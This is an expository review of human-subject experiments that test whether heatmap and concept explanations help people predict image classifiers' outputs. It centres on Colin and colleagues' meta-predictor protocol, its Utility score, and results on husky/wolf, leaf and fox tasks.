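# Do concept explanations help people predict a classifier's outputs? Forward simulation and meta-predictor experiments

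## Predicting a model's outputs as a test of understanding

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "husky" or "wolf". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from example pictures and store what they learn in millions of numerical weights that nobody can read as reasons. Explanation methods try to make a trained classifier easier to understand by producing something a person can inspect, such as a heatmap laid over the picture or a set of image patches to which the network responds alike. One way to test whether explanations help is to let people study them together with the classifier's outputs, and then ask what it will output for pictures they have not seen. The classifier whose outputs people try to predict is called the explained model. Researchers have run this test on heatmaps and, more recently, on concept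 explanations, which describe a decision through recurring visual or verbal features.

### A classifier that responds to snow

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it returned "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal's colour or pose. They then showed ten of its outputs to 27 graduate students who had all taken a machine learning course. Eight outputs were right, but the classifier called a husky on snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. Ten students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After the students saw the same pictures again with explanations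 showing which parts of each picture had influenced the output, three still trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

That is a good result for the explanations, although a second look at the same pictures may account for some of it. But the questions were about trust and reasons, and nobody had to predict the classifier's output for an eleventh picture. Suppose that picture shows a husky on a pale beach. A student who has concluded that the classifier detects snow will expect "husky". Under the rule Ribeiro and his co-authors describe, the classifier should return "wolf", because the bottom of the picture is light. The student predicts wrongly despite having found the explanation convincing and lowered their trust for a good reason.

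An explanation can convince people because it matches what they would have done themselves. For example, a heatmap that highlights a wolf's muzzle looks like a sensible reason for the label "wolf". *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) treats this as confirmation bias, because a person's agreement with the evidence in an explanation does not show that the model works that way.

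Some evidence suggests that people's ratings of an explanation are a poor guide to whether it helps them predict a classifier's outputs. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) had 32 undergraduates predict the outputs of classifiers for movie reviews and for income records, before and after seeing explanations, and also rate the explanations. The participants gave some of their best ratings to a composite of several methods. It raised their accuracy by 3.8 percentage points on the reviews and 0.3 on the income records, but neither change was statistically significant. Because each condition had so few people, these estimates are uncertain by about ten points either way, and a modest benefit could have gone undetected.

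### Where the test comes from

*Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) contains an early version of this idea. It proposed a method for summarising large image collections by picking out typical pictures ("prototypes") and atypical ones ("criticisms"), and it defined a method as interpretable "if a user can correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". In the pilot study (write-up reproduced in Jitkrittum's 2017 journal-club slides on the paper), participants saw six groups of animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and assigned a new picture to one of them. They were right 87.5% of the time with prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone and 56% with all the pictures. There were only four participants, so these percentages are weak evidence. The task also didn't meet the paper's own definition, because participants predicted which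 group an animal belonged to, and someone who knew foxes well could have done that without learning anything about a model.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, turned the idea into a general test. They sorted evaluations by how close they come to real use. In the closest, experts do their actual job with the system, such as doctors making diagnoses. The furthest involve no people and use a formula as a proxy for the explanation's quality. In between, people do simplified tasks, which costs less and does not require scarce experts. Two of the simplified tasks they listed are relevant here.

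In *forward simulation*, a person predicts what the explained model will output for a given input. Doshi-Velez and Kim specify that the person should predict this output whether or not it is correct. If the classifier mislabels a photo of a husky on snow, a participant who predicts "husky" has made an error, even though the animal is a husky. If *f* is the explained model and *ψ*(*x*) is the person's prediction for input *x*, the test estimates the probability that *ψ*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) over new inputs.

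In *counterfactual simulation*, a person is given an input and its output, then answers a question about changing that input. Doshi-Velez and Kim had people say what would have to change to get a different output. Hase and Bansal instead showed people an edited input and asked for the new output, since this is easier to do at scale than collecting people's own edits. Later work on language models has kept Hase and Bansal's version. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the predictor sees an original input, the model's answer to it and an altered input, and guesses the new answer, first without and then with an explanation of the original answer. For the snow classifier, a person could be shown a husky photo that it classified as a wolf and asked what it would output if grass replaced the snow.

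*Simulatability* is how accurately a person, or a program standing in for one, can predict the explained model's outputs, though usage varies somewhat. Hase and Bansal call a *model* simulatable when people can predict its behaviour on new inputs, whereas *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for how much *explanations* help with the prediction. The two can differ a lot, because people could predict a very simple model almost perfectly without an explanation, which would leave little room for one to help. A single accuracy figure is therefore little use for judging an explanation unless we also know how accurately people predict without it.

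Under the 2017 wording, participants see an explanation together with the input whose output they must predict, and many explanations display that output. LIME, introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, gives a predicted probability, as Hase and Bansal point out, so participants can often read off the answer. Colin and colleagues imagine the extreme case, a heatmap that encodes only the predicted class. People would score perfectly with it but learn nothing about how the classifier works. This problem, called label leakage, is the main reason their meta-predictor protocol shows explanations while people are learning but not during the test.

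### The psychological case for new inputs

Psychology offers an argument for testing people on new inputs instead of asking them to recall or restate the explanation: a major purpose of explanations is to help people with new cases. According to the psychologist Tania Lombrozo in *The structure and function of explanations* (2006), explaining an event means placing it under a general pattern, which determines which features of the event are relevant. If lightning explains a forest fire, then the lightning matters and the day of the week does not. A person who knows which features matter also knows which other cases to treat the same way.

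In an experiment by Rehder, which Lombrozo reviews, participants judged whether a property of one ant from an invented species would also hold for another. Without an explanation, they relied on the ants' overall similarity. When told that a particular feature caused the property, they extended it to ants with that feature, and overall similarity had almost no effect on their judgments. People predicting the snow classifier's outputs need to make the same shift, from considering how wolf-like the new animal looks to considering how light the ground is.

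In studies of learning, students who explain material to themselves remember it somewhat better, but according to Lombrozo the largest and most reliable benefit is on transfer problems, which go beyond the material. Williams and Lombrozo (2010) argue in *The role of explanation in discovery and generalization* that explaining pushes people to look for broad regularities. Lombrozo (2011) describes one of their experiments in *The Instrumental Value of Explanations*. Participants studied two kinds of alien robot. An obvious feature sorted the robots with 75% accuracy and a subtle one with 100%. Participants prompted to explain why each robot belonged to its kind found the subtle rule more often than those who described the robots, thought aloud or studied freely.

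Colin and colleagues cite this literature in support of their own experiments, and it seems to justify testing people on new inputs. It gives less reason to expect that the explanations will work. In most of these studies people built the explanation themselves, while someone looking at a heatmap is given one and has to turn it into a rule. Rehder's participants were also given explanations, but in plain words that named the cause. Lombrozo also reports that prompting people to explain can slow learning when no pattern covers all the cases, and there may well be no such pattern in a large neural network's outputs.

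### Where and what: two explanations of one picture

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) discusses a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon. A ResNet50, a widely used network trained here on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, classified it as "shovel".

An *attribution map* for this output is a heatmap of the pixels that an attribution method rates as important for it. Some methods base the rating on the gradient, which measures how much the score for "shovel" would change if a pixel changed very slightly. Others alter parts of the picture and record how the score changes. Both kinds of map show the viewer which regions mattered, but highlighting an astronaut does little to explain why an astronaut would affect the score for "shovel". Similarly, for closely related animals, Colin and colleagues remark that knowing that the ears matter does not tell anyone whether the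 network responds to pointed ears or round ones.

A *concept explanation* explains the output in terms of recurring features found in, or matched to, the network's internal activations, the numbers its intermediate layers compute for a picture. For the astronaut, CRAFT returned two influential concepts, each with a heatmap showing where in the picture it occurred (a concept attribution map). Fel and colleagues interpreted the first as "dirt", which is common in photographs of shovels, and the second as "ski pants", which people wear to clear snow from a driveway. The network had apparently responded to the spacesuit's trousers as it does to ski pants. Fel's doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), describes the step from attribution maps to concepts as a move from "where" to "what".

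People name the concepts. The method supplies image patches that activate the network in a similar way, and someone looks at them and decides that they show ski pants. This again leaves room for confirmation bias, and Fel and colleagues themselves warn that a concept that makes sense to humans need not be one the model uses to classify. But the concept explanation does let a reader make a guess about other pictures, namely that the model has a fair chance of labelling a person in padded trousers on bare earth "shovel", even with no shovel in sight. The guess may be false, but the reader can check it against the model and would be unlikely to have thought of it from the heatmap alone.

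Concepts can come from people or from the network. In TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Been Kim and colleagues published in 2018, a person first chooses a concept, such as stripes, and collects labelled pictures of it. The method finds the direction in the activations that corresponds to those pictures and measures how strongly the class score responds to a small step along it. The user knows from the start what the concept means, but TCAV can only test concepts that somebody thought of, so it is likely to miss unexpected ones such as ski pants. Later methods such as ACE and CRAFT extract concepts from the activations without labels. They can find features nobody was looking for, but the user then has to work out what each one is.

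Explanations also differ in scope. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's examples, a *local* explanation gives the reasons for one decision, such as the rejection of a particular loan application, and a *global* one gives general patterns. For a classifier, a global explanation covers a whole class. CRAFT's concepts for "chain saw" seem to be the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk, and the method ranks them by their influence on the output. A heatmap of where the blade and the jeans appear in one photograph is local. So are ordinary attribution maps, and a person who has studied ten of them must still work out what they have in common. A global list of concepts seems to help more directly with an unseen picture, although it does not show how strongly jeans and vegetation together affect the output when there is no saw.

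### What a correct prediction leaves open

Philosophers disagree on whether the purpose of explanation is prediction. Lombrozo contrasts Hempel and Oppenheim, who value explanations for their predictive force, with Strevens, who holds that understanding is valuable in itself. If Strevens is right, a prediction score misses part of what a good explanation provides. That omission is probably acceptable to someone who has to decide whether to rely on a classifier.

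The more practical worry is that people can predict a classifier's outputs correctly without understanding it. The easiest way is to ignore the classifier and give the true label, which scores 90% if the classifier is right 90% of the time. Hase and Bansal, as well as Colin and colleagues, therefore balance their texts or pictures between ones the classifier gets right and ones it gets wrong. With two classes, giving the true label is then right only about half the time.

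Balancing does not help when a student has learned a correlate of the model's rule instead of the rule itself. A student who believes that the classifier detects snow, when it actually responds to a light lower edge, will score the same as someone who knows the rule if the two features always occur together in the test and there are no pale beaches. Counterfactual questions can separate these two students, for instance by darkening the snow until it no longer counts as a light background, but an experimenter will only think of that edit if they already suspect what the classifier responds to. Knowing a correlate is enough to anticipate errors on more pictures of the same sort, but it fails once the pictures change.

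People can also understand part of a mechanism and still predict badly. Someone may know that ski pants count towards "shovel" but not how much dirt the network also needs to see. Or they may have the relevant knowledge and not apply it. Lombrozo describes a study by Legare and colleagues in which preschool children heard about a character choosing between two milkshakes, one of them contaminated, for example by a leaf. The children took the contamination into account more often when they explained a choice than when they predicted one, and some mentioned germs in their explanations but had not used that idea in their predictions.

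A low score on a simulation task is hard to interpret. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) treats these tasks as evidence, with caveats, about whether an explanation is faithful to the model and whether people can understand it. People can't use a complete list of the network's weights, even though it is perfectly faithful. A simple story about snow is easy to follow but slightly false. As Colin and colleagues note, both lead to poor predictions, and an experimenter can't tell from accuracy alone which fault to fix.

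## The meta-predictor protocol and its Utility score

People can get better at predicting a classifier's outputs for reasons unrelated to explanations. They may get used to the task, or they may recognize a wolf and predict correctly because the classifier is usually right about wolves. A test of explanations has to separate these effects from the effect of the explanations. Hase and Bansal tried to do this with movie reviews and income records. Colin and colleagues then designed a protocol for images, partly in response to two weaknesses they saw in that experiment. Later tests of the concept methods ACE and CRAFT reused the image protocol.

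### Predicting before and after an explanation

Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation. LIME approximates the classifier around one input with a simple weighted sum, and lists five words or data fields with their weights. Anchor gives a condition, such as the presence of a particular word, under which the classifier will very probably return the same output. Prototype explanations show a known example that the network treats as similar to the input. Decision-boundary explanations change the input a little at a time until the output flips. The fifth kind, the composite, combines the other four.

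In the forward test, participants first studied 16 examples with their true labels and the model's outputs. Then, without being able to see those examples, they predicted the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs (the pre-test). Next, they studied the same 16 examples with explanations added, and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again (the post-test). They never saw explanations of the new inputs. The estimated effect of the explanations was the change in accuracy from the pre-test to the post-test.

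The counterfactual test, which used edited inputs, also had two rounds. In both, participants saw the original input's true label and the model's output for it. In the second round, they also saw an explanation of that output. The explanation stayed visible, but because it was about the original input, it couldn't directly reveal the answer. Half of the edits didn't change the model's output.

One of the reviews read "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", and the classifier called it positive. The edited version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and kept "funny moment". LIME had put most of the positive weight on "funny" and "moment", so a reader could infer that the output would probably stay positive. Participants got five of six answers right with LIME or prototype explanations, compared with three of six before seeing them. Another review contained the word "bittersweet", which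 Anchor gave as its only condition for a positive output. The edit changed "bittersweet" to "teary", so Anchor's condition no longer applied and participants had no basis for predicting the new output.

Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 responses and made twenty comparisons, ten by type of data and ten by type of test. Only two results were clearly positive. LIME raised accuracy on the income records by 11.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 2 to 20), and prototypes raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests by 9.5 points (about 1 to 18). If no explanation had any effect, we would still expect about one of the twenty to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so two successes are fairly weak evidence. Most methods had only three or four participants per type of data, so the failures to find an effect are weak evidence too.

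### Two objections to the design

Colin and colleagues object to showing participants the true labels during the learning phase because they think the labels serve no purpose and can bias people, presumably by drawing their attention to the correct answer and away from the model's answer. This objection doesn't seem very strong. Participants saw the labels in both rounds, so the labels alone can't explain a change between the rounds. The labels also show which outputs are errors, which helps someone trying to work out where a model goes wrong.

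A more serious problem is that everyone worked without explanations first and with them afterwards. By the post-test of the forward task, participants had studied the same 16 examples twice and had already attempted every question once. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations alone, but no group went through both rounds without explanations, so we don't know how much people would have improved from practice alone.

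In the forward test, the average changes for the five methods ranged from −2.6 to +5.7 points and roughly cancelled out, which suggests that practice had little effect. In the counterfactual test, all five changes were positive, from 2.5 to 9.5 points. Every kind of explanation may help a bit when people can see it, or people may just do better the second time they see a question.

Some participants complained that they could not look back at the examples during the forward test and that they found it hard to remember what they had learned.

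### The protocol step by step

Fong and Vedaldi had earlier used "meta-predictor" for the explanation itself in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017). They defined an explanation as a rule that predicts how a black box will respond to certain inputs. Their first example was the rule that a robin classifier responds positively exactly when the picture shows a robin. Colin and colleagues instead use "meta-predictor" for the person who tries to form such a rule and then apply it.

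The 1,150 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and each earned $1.40 for five to eight minutes of work. Each participant worked with one of three classifiers. The first told huskies from wolves and relied on the background, like the one Ribeiro and his co-authors built. The second sorted leaves into two plant families. The third was a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet and tested on pictures of red foxes and kit foxes. Each task had only two possible answers, because a longer list would have given participants more to keep in mind.

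Participants began with a short version of the task, in which they used heatmaps to work out a model's rule and predicted its outputs for five pictures of cats. They then answered questions about the instructions, including whether the AI always makes the correct prediction. The study excluded anyone who failed either stage. These checks guard against misunderstandings of the task, since someone who thinks they should name the animal will score badly however good the explanations are.

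After the quiz, each participant joined one of eight conditions. In the baseline condition, people saw pictures and the model's outputs. In each of six explanation conditions, they also saw heatmaps from one attribution method. The eighth was a control condition. With about 30 people per condition, each task needed about 240 participants. Because each person took part in only one condition, everyone got the same amount of practice, so practice can't explain a difference between the groups.

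This arrangement requires groups large enough for differences in people's ability to average out. But it also lets researchers add a method later without repeating the old conditions, at a cost of about $50 per method and task. Fel and colleagues did this when they tested CRAFT, and their results table repeats the 2022 baseline figures. Such a comparison relies on the people recruited later being similar to those recruited earlier, because people are no longer randomly assigned to the groups being compared.

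A heatmap might help people just by making them look harder at the pictures. To check this, Colin and colleagues gave the control group a bottom-up saliency map, which marks the parts of a picture that stand out visually, without using the classifier. This map didn't noticeably help. The control group's accuracy was 0.95 times the baseline for huskies and wolves, 1.02 times for leaves and 0.94 times for foxes. These figures are too weak to support Colin and colleagues' conclusion that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The two shortfalls are three or four percentage points, which could easily be chance with about 30 people in a group.

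In each of three short sessions, participants studied five pictures with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for seven new ones, so just memorising the five examples would not help. Repeating the cycle let the experimenters see whether a method helped from the start or only after more examples. Participants never saw explanations of the test pictures or any true labels.

During each test, the five pictures from the current session stayed available on the screen in a "reservoir", to address the memory problem that Hase and Bansal had reported. This only partly solves the problem, because the reservoir leaves out pictures from earlier sessions. By the third test, a participant has studied fifteen pictures but can look back at only five.

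Each test included a catch trial to detect participants who were clicking at random. The trial showed an extra picture from the reservoir, and its answer was still on the screen or a short scroll away. Participants who got any of the three catch trials wrong were excluded.

Colin and colleagues screened participants strictly. They analysed 723 people (242 in the husky task, 240 in the leaf task and 241 in the fox task), which suggests that more than a third of the 1,150 recruits dropped out or failed a check. The practice session and the quiz came before people were divided into groups, so exclusions at that point can't favour one method over another. Exclusions through catch trials could favour one method if a confusing heatmap led more people to stop paying attention. The results describe careful participants, and casual users of a heatmap may well learn less from it.

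In the husky and fox tasks, the model was wrong on half of the pictures, so participants could not succeed just by naming the right animal. Colin and colleagues chose the two kinds of fox because the model confused them often enough to provide these errors.

They did not balance the leaves because they reasoned that people recruited online are unlikely to know botany. They also chose two plant families that nobody could separate by leaf shape alone. These choices account for what participants knew at the start, but not for what they could learn during the task. If the leaf classifier is mostly right, people learn to sort leaves by seeing its outputs, and can then predict the classifier even while using different cues. Baseline participants were already right 70% of the time after five pictures. A gain on the leaf task is therefore weaker evidence that people have understood the model than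 an equal gain on huskies and wolves.

### Why the explanation is absent at the test

Colin and colleagues hide the explanations during the test to prevent label leakage. Suppose a useless method tinted every picture red for "wolf" and blue for "husky". Participants might notice the code during the learning phase, but they couldn't use it on the untinted test pictures, so their accuracy should be about the same as in the baseline condition. If they do better, they must have learned something from the explanations that also applies to pictures without them.

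The danger is greater when one program writes the explanations and another learns to read them. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi et al., 2020) points out that two programs trained this way can settle on a trivial code, such as a full stop for a positive example and a comma for a negative one. The paper's method also withholds explanations at test time.

Another option is to keep the explanation visible and correct for leakage afterwards. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase et al., 2020) proposes this, with a language model as the predictor. The method splits the examples by whether the model can predict the output from the explanation alone, measures how much the explanation improves predictions in each group, and averages the two improvements. Hase and co-authors don't regard leakage as a fault in itself, since explanations written by people leaked the answer about 85% of the time in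 one dataset and 97% in another. Pruthi and co-authors doubt that averaging solves the problem when the leaking explanations are trivial. Removing the explanation is simpler and doesn't require estimating which explanations leak.

The protocol does not stop every kind of leak. When the experimenter replaces class names with codes such as "Class 1", explanations shown during the learning phase can still reveal which real class each code stands for, as Poché and colleagues showed with language models as predictors. This leak doesn't affect the human experiments, which used the animals' real names.

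Hiding the explanation also limits the test to measuring whether people have learned rules they can apply without it. A doctor or engineer who uses heatmaps at work would normally have one for the case at hand. An explanation that helps only with the picture it belongs to would score no better than the baseline. This may be true of the prototypes tested by Hase and Bansal, which did well in the counterfactual test, where they stayed in view, but changed accuracy by −2.6 points in the forward test. Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may help only when people can see them next to the input. Other experiments leave concept explanations in view, so they answer a somewhat different question.

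### Computing the score

Colin and colleagues express the benefit of an explanation method as a ratio of two accuracies:

Utility-*K* = P(*ψ*⁽ᴷ⁾(*x*) = *f*(*x*)) / P(*ψ*⁽⁰⁾(*x*) = *f*(*x*))

Here *f*(*x*) is the explained model's output for a test picture *x*, and P is the probability of a correct prediction over the test pictures. *ψ*⁽ᴷ⁾ is a participant who has studied *K* examples with explanations. *ψ*⁽⁰⁾ is a participant who has studied the same *K* examples and outputs without explanations, so the notation is a little misleading, because the zero suggests no training. A Utility score of 1 means that the explanations made no difference, and a score below 1 means that people predicted worse with them.

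The formula doesn't use the picture's true label, so researchers could in principle compute the score on unlabelled pictures, or for a model that relies on features no person would use. They still need labels to prepare the experiment, because they have to choose pictures so that half of the model's outputs are wrong.

Each of the three sessions adds five new examples, so *K* takes the values 5, 10 and 15. Colin and colleagues say they combine the three Utility-*K* values into a single Utility score by taking the area under the curve of Utility-*K* against *K*.

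Grad-CAM, for example, is an attribution method that produces coarse heatmaps. Colin and colleagues report that participants who studied its heatmaps in the husky task were right 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% of the time in the three tests, while baseline participants were right 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9% of the time. Dividing the Grad-CAM accuracy by the baseline accuracy for each session gives Utility-*K* values of 1.39, 1.29 and 1.34. The area under the straight lines joining these points, from *K* = 5 to *K* = 15, is about 13.3. Dividing this by the interval's width of 10 gives about 1.33, on a scale where 1 means no gain.

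The published score of 1.34 equals the average accuracy with Grad-CAM (82.5%) divided by the average baseline accuracy (61.6%). This ratio of averages fits the other published scores for the husky task at least as well as the area does. In the CRAFT paper, Fel and colleagues also describe the metric as accuracy averaged over the three sessions and normalised by the baseline accuracy. So the researchers seem to have used the ratio of averages instead of the area in the definition. The discrepancy is tiny, but it matters to anyone trying to reproduce the tables.

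### Reading a ratio

Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the baseline sets a ceiling on the Utility score. The table shows the ceiling for each task and how many percentage points of accuracy equal a Utility gain of 0.1. Both are calculated from the average baseline accuracy over the three sessions.

| Task | Baseline accuracy | Highest possible Utility | Points per 0.1 of Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 61.6% | 1.62 | 6.2 |
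| Leaves | 75.2% | 1.33 | 7.5 |
| Red fox or kit fox | 59.9% | 1.67 | 6.0 |

A method that taught every participant to predict the leaf classifier perfectly would score 1.33, slightly less than Grad-CAM scored on huskies and wolves with an accuracy of 82.5%. Comparing scores between tasks can be misleading. Within one task, all the methods share a baseline, so Utility ranks them in the same order as average accuracy.

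Equal ratios can also represent unequal gains. Explanations that raise accuracy from 50% to 60% have a Utility of 1.2, and so do explanations that raise it from 75% to 90%. The first gain is 10 percentage points and removes a fifth of the participants' errors, while the second is 15 points and removes three fifths. For someone deciding whether to rely on a classifier, the number of outputs they still mispredict probably matters more than the ratio. The published tables give the accuracy for every session, so readers can calculate the gain in points.

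The ratio is also uncertain. About 30 people formed the baseline group in the husky task, and each predicted 21 new outputs, so the 61.6% baseline comes from roughly 630 answers. Even if every answer were independent, the true baseline could plausibly be about four points higher or lower. That would put Grad-CAM's Utility between about 1.26 and 1.43, before allowing for uncertainty in its own accuracy. Answers from the same person tend to resemble each other, which makes the real range wider. Because every method in the task has the same denominator, an unusually weak baseline group would inflate all of their Utility scores.

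People may also have learned something even when the score is close to 1. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) argue in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* that people who have seen only a few examples find it hard to predict a model's outputs. Their participants guessed whether a classifier would call a hotel review genuine or fake, then edited the review to make the classifier less confident. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues withheld explanations during the test, as Colin and colleagues did, and placed one test review after every two learning reviews so that participants had less to remember.

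People who had seen the weights a simple classifier gave to individual words predicted its outputs with 54.5% accuracy, compared with 53.1% for people who had seen no explanations. The difference is well within the margin of error and would give a Utility score of about 1.03. But in the editing task during the test, this first group lowered the classifier's confidence by an average of 8.9 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for the group without explanations. The people who had seen the weights had apparently learned which words mattered but couldn't add up their effects across a whole review. Similarly, someone who has studied fifteen pictures of foxes could have a correct idea of one feature the network uses but be unable to tell when other features will outweigh it.

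## What attribution maps achieved in the three scenarios

Colin and colleagues tested six attribution methods on three classifiers, each chosen to represent a different reason for wanting an explanation: finding out whether a model is biased, learning from a model that does something most people can't, and understanding why a generally good model makes mistakes. The maps helped people predict the outputs of the biased model and, to a lesser degree, the model that sorted leaves, but not those of a network that confused two kinds of fox. That failure did a lot to turn researchers' attention to concept explanations.

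### The classifiers and the maps

The husky and wolf classifier was an InceptionV1, the network Ribeiro and his co-authors had used. Colin and colleagues biased it with a similar set of photographs, so that it classified images by the background (snow or grass) instead of the animal. Explanations had helped people notice the snow in the original experiment, so this scenario also served as a check on the new protocol, which would have been suspect if people had not benefited here.

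The leaf classifier separated the birch family (Betulaceae) from the spindle family (Celastraceae). Participants could not use leaf shape as a cue, so they had to rely on details such as the veins and the margin. Palaeobotanists face the same kind of problem. The scenario tested whether people with no strategy of their own could learn the model's strategy from the maps.

The third classifier, a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, had no deliberate bias. Colin and colleagues expected it to resemble real applications, where it is hard to know in advance what a model relies on. They also wanted to see whether a better-designed experiment would change the result of Shen and Huang, who had found that attribution maps did not help people on ImageNet.

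Four of the six methods use the gradient at each pixel and tend to produce speckled maps. Saliency rates each pixel by how strongly the class score responds to a tiny change in it. Gradient-Input multiplies that sensitivity by the pixel's value. Integrated Gradients adds up the sensitivities along a gradual path from a blank picture to the real one, and SmoothGrad averages the maps for many slightly noisy copies of the picture.

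Occlusion covers one patch of the picture at a time and records how far the class score falls. Grad-CAM takes the activations from a late layer of the network, which form a coarse grid over the picture, and weights them by their influence on the class score. Its maps look like smooth blobs.

### The scores

The table gives the Utility scores, with the average accuracy over the three tests in brackets. An asterisk marks a method that did significantly better than the baseline.

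| Map shown while learning | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Red fox or kit fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 1 (61.6%) | 1 (75.2%) | 1 (59.9%) |
| Control map | 0.95 (58.6%) | 1.02 (76.7%) | 0.94 (56.1%) |
| Saliency | 1.06 (65.6%) | 1.13* (84.8%) | 1.00 (60.0%) |
| Gradient-Input | 1.06 (65.7%) | 1.05 (79.6%) | 0.95 (56.7%) |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 (71.1%) | 1.11* (83.4%) | 0.98 (58.7%) |
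| SmoothGrad | 1.20* (74.0%) | 1.13* (85.0%) | 0.93 (55.6%) |
| Occlusion | 1.22* (74.9%) | 1.10 (82.6%) | 0.92 (55.4%) |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* (82.5%) | 1.10 (82.6%) | 0.90 (53.7%) |

For each task, Colin and colleagues first ran an analysis of variance (ANOVA), which tests whether the averages of the eight groups differ more than expected by chance. For the two tasks with a clear overall difference, they then used Tukey's test to compare each method with the baseline. Tukey's test corrects for the number of comparisons, so these results are less likely to be due to chance than the two isolated successes in Hase and Bansal's experiment.

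In the husky and wolf scenario, accuracy differed between the groups (F(7,234) = 9.19, p < 0.001), and the condition accounted for about 9% of the variation. Grad-CAM (p < 0.001), Occlusion (p = 0.01) and SmoothGrad (p = 0.034) beat the baseline. Grad-CAM's effect was large in practical terms, since after only five pictures its participants predicted better than the baseline group did in any test. Highlighting the snow seems to have been enough for most people to work out the classifier's rule.

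The leaf results are weaker, although the groups again differed (F(7,232) = 4.29, p < 0.001). The condition explained about 4% of the variation. Saliency (p = 0.004), SmoothGrad (p = 0.007) and Integrated Gradients (p = 0.03) significantly beat the baseline, while the other three did not. But less than one percentage point separates Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and Occlusion, so all three probably helped by about the same amount.

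The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats the leaf task as an example of using machine learning to educate people. The maps show which parts of an image a competent model relies on, and people learn to classify the leaves themselves. Part of the gain would then come from botanical knowledge. The textbook also notes that Saliency's advantage didn't grow with more examples. Participants who saw Saliency maps were right 88.7% of the time in the second test but 82.4% in the third, when the baseline group had its best score (78.6%).

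Colin and colleagues call SmoothGrad the most useful method they tested because it was the only one to beat the baseline in both tasks. But Grad-CAM has a higher average Utility over those two tasks (1.22, compared with about 1.17 for SmoothGrad), and it stays ahead when the fox scenario is included. Grad-CAM is also the better choice for finding a simple bias.

On foxes, the groups did not differ significantly (ANOVA, F(7,233) = 1.26, p > 0.05). Saliency matched the baseline, and the other five methods scored below it. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a benefit of about five points for one method. The baseline group may also have scored a little high by chance, since the control group did worse too. Even with a generous allowance for chance, any benefit on foxes would be much smaller than Grad-CAM's on huskies.

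On the fox task, the baseline group's accuracy in the three tests was 58.8%, 62.2% and 58.8%, so it was no higher after ten additional examples. Between the first and last tests, baseline participants improved by about seven percentage points on huskies and nine on leaves, which suggests that the fox task was hard in a different way. The fox network may not have had a rule that people could learn from fifteen pictures, whatever explanations accompanied them.

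### Why Saliency did better on leaves than on huskies

Saliency was one of the two weakest methods on huskies and wolves but tied for the top score on leaves, a reversal that Colin and colleagues describe as surprising. The size of the cue may explain it. The biased husky-wolf classifier used the background, which fills a large part of the picture. Saliency marks individual pixels, and dots scattered over snow and fur don't clearly show that the snow matters. Leaf veins and margins are thin, so a map that picks out fine detail can trace them, whereas a Grad-CAM blob also covers the area around them.

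Fel's thesis gives some support for this. He found that maps from methods that alter the picture and watch the output consisted mostly of broad, slow changes in brightness, while gradient maps contained a good deal of fine texture. After inspecting thousands of heatmaps, he also reports that Saliency and SmoothGrad tend to give similar explanations, while Occlusion belongs to a second cluster and Grad-CAM to a third.

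The explanation is plausible, but it came after the results, and the evidence from leaves is weak. Saliency's lead over Grad-CAM there is about two percentage points, compared with Grad-CAM's lead of 17 points on huskies. SmoothGrad's results are also harder to explain this way, because its maps are fine-grained too, yet they helped with the coarse background cue. Averaging over noisy copies of the image may remove enough of the speckle for the background region to stand out.

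People may also have needed more time to learn to read Saliency maps. In the husky scenario, participants who saw them started slightly below the baseline (53.9%) but reached 73.3% in the third test, about the same as those who saw Integrated Gradients. With more examples, they might have caught up with the SmoothGrad group too.

### Were the fox maps unfaithful or too complex?

People can't learn to predict a network from a map that misrepresents it, so Colin and colleagues checked whether the fox maps were less faithful, meaning that the marked pixels mattered less to the network's output. They used Deletion, a metric that removes the highest-rated pixels a few at a time and tracks the class score. A faster drop in the score indicates a more faithful map.

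Faithfulness measured this way didn't explain the failure on foxes. It also didn't identify the useful methods in the other two tasks, where some of the least useful maps were among the most faithful. Colin and colleagues suggest that focusing too much on faithfulness may even make explanations less useful. Their data are not enough to support this, since they compared only six methods in each task and describe the relation between faithfulness and usefulness as weak.

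Another possibility is that Deletion is a poor measure of faithfulness. Removing pixels creates pictures unlike any the network saw in training, so the network's score may fall because the picture is strange rather than because the pixels were important. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) makes this criticism and describes a deliberately wrong method, Fake-CAM, that can outscore the best real methods on existing metrics. Methods also score better when they internally use the same replacement for removed pixels as the metric does.

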